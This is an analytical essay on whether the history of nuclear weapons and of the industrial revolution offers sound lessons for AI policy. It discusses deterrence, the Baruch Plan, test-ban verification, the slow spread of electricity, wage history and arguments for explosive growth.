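During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and co-authors adapted this idea to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, and called their version "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". As Hatz describes it, a country would hesitate to seek dominance through superintelligence if its rivals could attack the infrastructure it needed. The idea is attractive because deterrence might work without a treaty or much trust, provided that data centres remained easy to find and damage.

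Mutual Assured AI Malfunction is less like Cold War deterrence than its name suggests. Nuclear retaliation punishes an attack that has already happened, whereas sabotage would stop a rival from finishing an AI project. A closer precedent is Israel's 1981 bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor, after which Iraq continued its nuclear work in secret.

Sabotage would also need a trigger that both sides could recognise. Panda points out in a paper for the Federation of American Scientists that the bombing of Hiroshima revealed the atomic bomb to the world, but that AI may have no such moment. Even the first Soviet test was less obvious than it now seems. American aircraft collected radioactive traces of it in 1949, but analysts disagreed about the cause, and President Truman apparently remained sceptical for years.

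Deterrence theory can also lead to nearly opposite advice. According to Hatz, Seth Baum and co-authors proposed threatening retaliation against anyone who attacked essential AI infrastructure, so that rival powers could coexist. If that threat were convincing, it would undermine the threat of sabotage. The choice between the two depends on how visible and vulnerable AI projects are and what their owners would do after an attack, so a government can't settle it by appealing to the Cold War.

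### The plan that failed in 1946

In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan for an international authority over nuclear energy. The authority would control the raw materials and have a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. The United States would give up its bombs, but only after the controls were in place. The Soviet Union rejected the plan.

Hatz reports two main accounts of the failure. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe (2021) blame growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. Benjamin Boudreaux and co-authors at RAND (2025) emphasise that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They conclude that rivals will not regard an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's advantage. In their view, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers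 were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb spreading.

The RAND lesson fits AI fairly well because it depends on bargaining rather than nuclear physics. A country that is behind but expects to catch up has a reason to refuse a freeze on almost any important technology. But the lesson is too broad. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also locked in an advantage for the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967, and most other countries still joined. Many of them had no prospect of a bomb and gained something from the treaty. The lesson therefore applies more strongly to China than to a country with no advanced AI industry.

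The Soviet Union was already working on its own bomb in 1946, and Stalin might have refused even a fairer plan than the Baruch Plan. Zaidi and Dafoe warn about the limits of learning from a single case.

### The critics' case

Gibbons thinks the nuclear comparison has prevailed over the many others proposed for AI and is misdirecting policy. She quotes a Foreign Affairs essay by Panda and Christopher LaRoche, who argue that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of a powerful, general-purpose capability. An American president alone can order a nuclear launch, and Gibbons sees a useful parallel with company heads who decide whether to release a model. But the harm from a released model comes later, when other people misuse it.

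Other critics emphasise that AI is a general-purpose technology, used across most of the economy. AI Frontiers calls AI policy based on nuclear precedents conceptually flawed, largely for this reason. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists meeting added that private companies lead the research, so the government can't manage AI through centralised secrecy or direct control. Several writers in Hatz's review contrast today's disagreement about the risks of AI with the shared alarm after Hiroshima. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, warns that equating AI with a nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking of the arms race.

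These objections weaken some lessons more than others. Public release of a model is a serious problem for inspections and chip controls, because the model may spread after it has been trained. It does much less to weaken the argument that a rival will refuse an unfair freeze. Shared alarm about the bomb did not save the Baruch Plan, so the contrast with 1945 is also weaker than it looks.

Private ownership of AI is a strong argument against a new Manhattan Project, but not against comparing AI with nuclear power stations, many of which private companies run under government licences. Altman has suggested an AI version of the American nuclear regulator. Hatz describes proposals to make AI developers show that certain risks fall below an agreed limit, as nuclear operators must. This would be harder for AI developers, because nobody can yet inspect a large AI model and reliably estimate how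 its parts might fail, as engineers can with a reactor's design. Countries can still regulate AI without waiting for a treaty, and in the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026), LaRoche and Panda argue that governing AI at home is more urgent than building an international framework.

### Can a looser comparison escape Fischer's charge?

Hatz accepts most of these differences but thinks the critics expect the wrong thing from the comparison. She reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history to give advice about AI, and found that many used it for something other than a policy to copy. Some took concepts from it, such as deterrence and strategic stability. Others used it to warn about what would fail, or to show that governments had once seriously considered very ambitious plans. She argues that none of these uses requires AI to be closely similar to nuclear weapons.

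This is a good answer to critics who reject the whole comparison because of a list of differences. It also avoids the didactic fallacy in its plainest form, since a writer can borrow a concept without recommending a past policy. But a borrowed concept can bring assumptions. "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" is partly a description of a rivalry and partly advice on surviving it, and the advice works only if countries can detect and stop each other's projects.

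Warnings need more similarity than Hatz suggests. She includes two kinds. One is that a nuclear success, such as IAEA inspection, may fail for AI because the conditions are different, and here the differences do provide the lesson. The other is that a nuclear failure, such as the Baruch Plan, may happen again with AI. That is an ordinary historical analogy, so the rule of relevance requires that the cause of the old failure be present again.

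Using history to widen the range of options is the safest of the three uses. Zaidi and Dafoe found that people seriously considered ideas between 1944 and 1951 that would normally have seemed extreme. This shows that international control of a technology is thinkable. It doesn't show that such control would work for AI, and the failure of the Baruch Plan is a reason for doubt.

Hatz's review also can't show how often comparing AI to nuclear weapons helps. She left out works that discussed the comparison without engaging closely with a nuclear case or making recommendations, so her sample favours writers who thought there was something to learn. Her evidence shows what they used the comparison for, but not whether it improved their advice.

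### Three inspections or seven

Daley makes a more limited comparison. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Americans wanted seven. Scientists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site, where they might also spy. Daley points out that each government based its number on how much uncertainty it could accept, not on a technical calculation. They failed to agree, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests.

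Daley applies this to an imagined agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare in advance any training run above a certain size. A joint body would compare records of chip use with other evidence, and could ask for closer access if something looked wrong. The agreement would provide warning without capping what either country could build. But the records that reassured one country might also expose the other's secrets, and better AI tools would let inspectors infer more from the same records. Improving detection could therefore make the inspected country less willing to cooperate.

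He calls the comparison "methodological, not strategic". He takes from 1963 a method for examining an agreement, which is to ask what inspectors must see and what else they would learn. He does not assume that the United States and China will want an agreement for the same reasons the superpowers did. Some nuclear treaties depended partly on each side accepting that it was vulnerable to the other. If a large lead in AI could become a lasting monopoly, the leading country might have no reason to accept monitoring.

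This largely answers Fischer's objection. The test-ban dispute arose because the evidence was uncertain and inspection would reveal secrets, and the same is true of Daley's imagined agreement. Daley also states when his advice would no longer apply. Negotiators can't use his comparison to predict whether the two governments would agree, but it can help them see that better monitoring technology will not settle the matter for them.

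Looking at the wider history of nuclear verification, Panda and McKeon similarly think the main obstacles have been political. The test ban supports their view. Methods of detecting underground explosions improved greatly after 1963, and the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests provided for a worldwide network of sensors to check compliance, but the treaty has still not come into force.

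## Does the industrial revolution show what AI will do?

In 1965 the historian Bruce Mazlish edited *The Railroad and the Space Program*, in which scholars tried to predict how space travel would change American society by studying how railways had changed it in the nineteenth century. Fischer respected the scholars but thought they might as well have consulted an astrologer. He called their mistake the fallacy of prediction by analogy, since the space programme had barely begun and nobody could yet check the comparison. He found their conclusions about space flimsy, obvious or too vague to be proved wrong. He thought the book was much more useful on railways, because the comparison suggested ideas about the past that an economic historian could test.

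Anyone who predicts the effects of AI from steam or electricity runs the same risk. Fischer lists "industrial revolution" among metaphors that distort people's understanding without their noticing. He doesn't explain why, but "revolution" suggests a sudden overthrow, and the British economy changed slowly. Crafts (2020) estimates in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* that output per worker rose by a little under 0.4 per cent a year in the 60 years after 1770.

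AI is at least easier to study this way than space travel was in 1965, because people already use it widely and there is some evidence of its effects. That evidence matters because writers have drawn very different lessons from the same history. Some expect AI to spread slowly, some expect workers to wait a long time for their share of the gains, and others expect the economy to grow faster than ever.

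### Electricity in the factory

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The economic historian Paul David replied that it was too soon to be disappointed, because electricity had taken decades to make factories more productive. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) traces the spread of electric power in American factories after Thomas Edison introduced central generating stations in 1881. At the end of that decade electric motors still provided well under half of one per cent of the factories' mechanical power. Their share was roughly 5 per cent in 1899 and 11 per cent in 1904, and it passed half only around 1919.

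The productivity gains came at the end of this period. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) found that for about three decades manufacturing output had grown by less than 1 per cent a year relative to the labour and capital used. Between 1919 and 1929 the figure was more than 5 per cent a year, and 13 of the 14 main industry groups did better than in the previous decade.

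In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a steel shaft that ran the length of the building (BBC, *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*). Many owners who bought electric motors kept the shafts and used each motor to drive a group of machines. The larger benefits came when every machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, use lighter single-storey buildings, and repair one department without stopping the others. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) concludes that the extra output from the same workers and equipment mattered more than the energy savings.

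David and Wright give several reasons for the delay. Old factories still worked, so replacing them did not pay. Utility electricity became much cheaper only after 1914–17, partly because regulation changed. Mass immigration from Europe also ended, and by the early 1920s hourly wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. This encouraged employers to look for reliable, longer-serving workers, who suited the new factories. The investment boom of the 1920s then gave firms a chance to build new factories.

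David also showed mathematically that a cost-saving technology adds most to productivity growth after it has spread more than halfway. For example, if new factories produce goods at half the old cost and account for a share D of output, the average cost is 1 − D/2 times the old cost. If D follows the usual S-shaped curve, it rises fastest at 50 per cent. But because the average cost keeps falling as D rises, an equal saving becomes a larger percentage of it, and the percentage fall in cost is greatest when D is about 59 per cent.

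David did not think this history could predict the future of computers. He noticed that electric motors before 1914 and computers after 1979 had both gained on older equipment at about 26 per cent a year, but warned that the match was probably a coincidence. He argued only that a surge in productivity could still come. American productivity growth did rise in the later 1990s, but it fell back about a decade later. By contrast, David and Wright trace the high growth that lasted into the 1970s partly to the factories of the 1920s.

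### Which of the delays apply to AI?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply the lesson of slow spread to AI and expect its transformative effects to take decades. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they still expect large effects. They separate the invention of AI methods from three later stages, which are product development, early use, and the changes in organisations and law that allow people to benefit fully. In a September 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that their forecast does not require AI progress to stall, because each later stage has its own speed limit.

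The critical essay *AI is not normal technology* (2026) accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but objects that this does not show that AI is continuous with past technologies. The objection is fair because, under the rule of relevance, electricity's slow start is evidence about AI only if whatever delayed electricity also delays AI.

Some of the causes of slow adoption have weakened. A factory owner had to wait for cheap power and then pay for new machinery, but an office worker can use a new AI model on an old laptop the day it is released. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that new features now reach users almost at once, though they think this has made the whole process only slightly faster. Old equipment still causes some delay, since many organisations keep their records in systems that AI can't easily use. Narayanan and Kapoor also point to American air traffic control, which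 still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

The need to reorganise work applies much more strongly. A company that gives its staff a chatbot but keeps the same meetings, approvals and job descriptions is like the owner who bought a motor but kept the shafts. A hospital may also need new rules on who is responsible for a mistaken diagnosis, and it can't write those rules alone.

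The economist Jack Triplett objected to David's comparison because the price of computing had fallen far faster than the price of electricity. David replied that the speed of the change depended on how easily firms could alter everything around the new machine, so a cheaper machine would not necessarily spread much faster. His reply also applies to AI that only answers questions. It is weaker for AI that can do the reorganising, such as rewriting old software or training staff, because an electric motor could not redesign a factory. AI that took over this work would be the kind of intervening change that makes the lesson of the dynamo out of date, although it would not remove the need for new laws or for managers willing to change.

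### Use and economic effect

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, less than four years after ChatGPT's release. This doesn't show that AI has spread far faster than electric motors, which took almost four decades to provide half of American factory power. David's figure for motors is a share of the power that did the work, so it isn't comparable to a count of weekly users, some of whom may have made only one request. A closer equivalent would be the share of a country's work that people do with AI, or that AI does alone.

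Narayanan and Kapoor make this point with the phrase "deployment is not diffusion". They reported that almost a year after the first of ChatGPT's "thinking" models appeared, fewer than 1 per cent of users on any given day chose these models, which reason at length before answering. They also reported that this changed dramatically once OpenAI made ChatGPT choose the model automatically. Their example supports both sides, because access did not guarantee use, but a change to the product removed the obstacle without users having to learn a new habit.

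Even daily use of AI may have a small economic effect if AI speeds up only some stages of a job. A laboratory that uses AI to think of hypotheses faster still has to test them, so experiments become the bottleneck. Narayanan and Kapoor find that AI often helps with tasks that earlier technology had already made quick, while regulation and other outside limits hold back the rest.

If AI instantly does the work that used to take half of a project's time, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project is only twice as fast. Similarly, when factories adopted the dynamo, a new motor helped less if the rest of the factory stayed the same. Experiments may not remain a bottleneck in science, though, since laboratories may automate them too.

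Steam was also slow to affect the whole economy because the industries that used it were at first too small to change the national figures. The IMF (2025) cites Crafts's finding that, for this reason, the gains came only after 1830. This cause of delay probably matters less for AI, which people in many industries began using at about the same time.

### A lesson for governments

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding draws a lesson for national strategy from the same history. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that a country gains most by spreading a general-purpose technology through its economy, even if another country invented it. Germany had outstanding chemists in the late nineteenth century, but the United States applied basic chemical processes across more industries. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics, but computers spread further through the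 American economy. In *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies* (2023), Ding told the commission that later recommended a Manhattan Project for AI that China looked far less formidable when judged by how well it spread technology. He recommended teaching AI engineering more widely, for example through community colleges, in the Asia Experts Forum interview *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*.

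In the roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), Daniel Drezner objects that a government can't act on Ding's theory unless it can tell in advance which new technology will turn out to be general-purpose. This is a serious problem for the theory in general, but a smaller one for AI, which lawyers, programmers and scientists already use. Drezner's second objection, that few politicians will still be in office to receive the credit if the benefits take decades, is harder to answer.

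China's government may have reached a conclusion similar to Ding's. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), Chinese policymakers are less interested in reaching artificial general intelligence than in using AI to improve many industries. If they succeed, Ding would have to revise his judgement that the United States is better placed, though his theory would still hold.

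In Senate testimony, Ding (2023) also limited his lesson, saying that it concerned long-run economic competition and had less bearing on other ways AI might affect national security. A country where AI spreads slowly could still be the first to use it in a dangerous weapon. Ding's history therefore can't show whether a country should race for a military advantage, which is the question the comparison with nuclear weapons was supposed to answer.

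### Who gained from the machines?

Some writers accept that workers eventually benefited from industrialisation but emphasise how long this took. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, calculated that British output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 12 per cent. Between 1840 and 1900 output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent. He named the first period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers as it was ending.

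Allen explains both periods with one model. New machines increased the demand for capital, which raised profits. Capitalists saved and invested part of those profits, and by the middle of the century there was enough capital for wages to rise along with output. On this account, industrialisation itself caused the pause in wage growth, so a new wave of machines might cause another.

Crafts disputes this with newer data. He estimates that output per worker grew by about 38 per cent between 1780 and 1840. He also argues that Allen used the wrong measure of wages to calculate workers' share of national income. Allen had measured what wages could buy, but the prices of what workers made, such as cotton cloth, had fallen relative to the prices of what they bought. Once Crafts allows for this, workers' share rises slightly, from 55.8 per cent in 1800 to 60.2 per cent in 1860, whereas Allen had it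 falling to 44.4 per cent. Crafts concludes that economists who want a historical warning about AI and workers' share of income "must look elsewhere".

Even on his corrected figures, output per worker rose 1.6 times as much as the buying power of wages between 1770 and 1840. Whether the lesson applies to AI depends on what caused that gap, and machines may have had little to do with it. Other historians have blamed bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and tariffs on imported grain. Crafts adds that the population was growing by more than 1 per cent a year, which in earlier centuries would have cut wages by about a quarter. Most rich countries now have slow population growth and cheap food, so someone who expects AI to hold wages down needs a different reason.

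The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue in *Power and Progress* (2023) that new technology raises wages when it creates new tasks for people and when workers have enough power to claim a share of the gains. If it only replaces workers, the owners can keep most of the benefit. Cotton weavers experienced both effects. Mechanical spinning first increased demand for handloom weavers by making yarn cheap, and then the power loom destroyed their trade. Later in the nineteenth century, railways and new industries created many jobs, while trade unions and the wider right to vote strengthened workers' position.

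Acemoglu and Johnson's lesson comes close to the conditional claims Fischer wanted, because they specify when to expect wages to rise and when not to. A government can ask whether AI is giving nurses new tasks or only reducing their number. But their account is harder to test than Allen's, because new tasks and stronger unions arrived in the same decades and historians can't easily separate their effects.

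### Could growth itself speed up?

Other writers look at a much longer period and see the industrial revolution as a precedent for faster growth. In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), the economist Robin Hanson estimated that the world economy doubled roughly every 900 years when most people farmed and about every 15 years after industrialisation. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to months. Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) considers growth of more than 30 per cent a year, which would double the economy in under three years, and finds no good economic reason to rule it out this century.

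Davidson's argument depends on a feedback loop that the economist Michael Kremer described in 1993. More people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people. In a simple version, technology's percentage growth rate is proportional to population, and population is proportional to the level of technology, A. Then dA/dt = cA², where c is a constant, and each doubling of A takes half as long as the one before. The loop broke when richer families began having fewer children. AI might restore it, because a richer economy could build more computers, which could do research that leads to better computers.

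This is more than an analogy because it includes a cause that could operate again. But the equation makes A infinite in a finite time, which is impossible, so something must eventually stop the process. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) that the limit may come from essential tasks that are hard to improve. For example, an experiment may take a month to run however quickly someone designs it.

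Technologies have helped improve themselves before. Early steam engines pumped water out of the coal mines that fuelled them, and engineers design computer chips on computers. In both cases people still did most of the inventing, so the supply of inventors limited progress. AI would differ if it replaced the inventors. In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted that automation would soon increase the effective workforce of each leading AI company from thousands to hundreds of thousands.

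On the day that prediction appeared, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it said had helped build itself. In the announcement, quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026), OpenAI said Codex was speeding up its research projects and that many of its researchers and engineers described their job as fundamentally different from two months earlier. These descriptions don't show how much faster the models themselves were improving.

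The announcement is still awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote in 2025 that AI was nowhere close to improving itself in a self-sustaining way, and conceded in a footnote that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if that happened. However, faster research is not yet explosive growth, which would require each improvement to make the next one come sooner. AI companies can also adopt AI unusually easily, because they build the tool, can quickly test much of its output, and need little outside permission to change how they work. OpenAI's experience is therefore stronger evidence against slow AI development than against slow adoption in hospitals and courts.

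### Workers and horses

If AI did replace inventors and most other workers, the usual reassurance from the industrial revolution might fail too. The economist Wassily Leontief suggested in 1983 that human labour could lose its importance, as horses did when farmers bought tractors. According to the economic historian Gregory Clark's *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), England had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. Clark points out that every horse could have kept its job at some wage, but that wage would not have covered its feed.

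People escaped the fate of horses in the nineteenth century because they could do things that engines could not. The online essay *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* argues that people turned to work that used their brains when machines took over from muscle, and raises the question of what they would turn to if machines took over that work too. The comparison with horses therefore depends on whether AI will also be able to do the new jobs it creates, and do them more cheaply than people. Some jobs, such as priest or football player, may survive because customers want a person to do them. Unlike horses, people can also vote and own shares, so they could live on something other than wages if governments arranged it.

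Employment figures from the first years of AI can't settle the question. The number of working horses in England kept rising for decades after the first railways opened, partly because the railways needed horses to carry goods to and from the stations. The number fell only when motor vehicles could do that work too.
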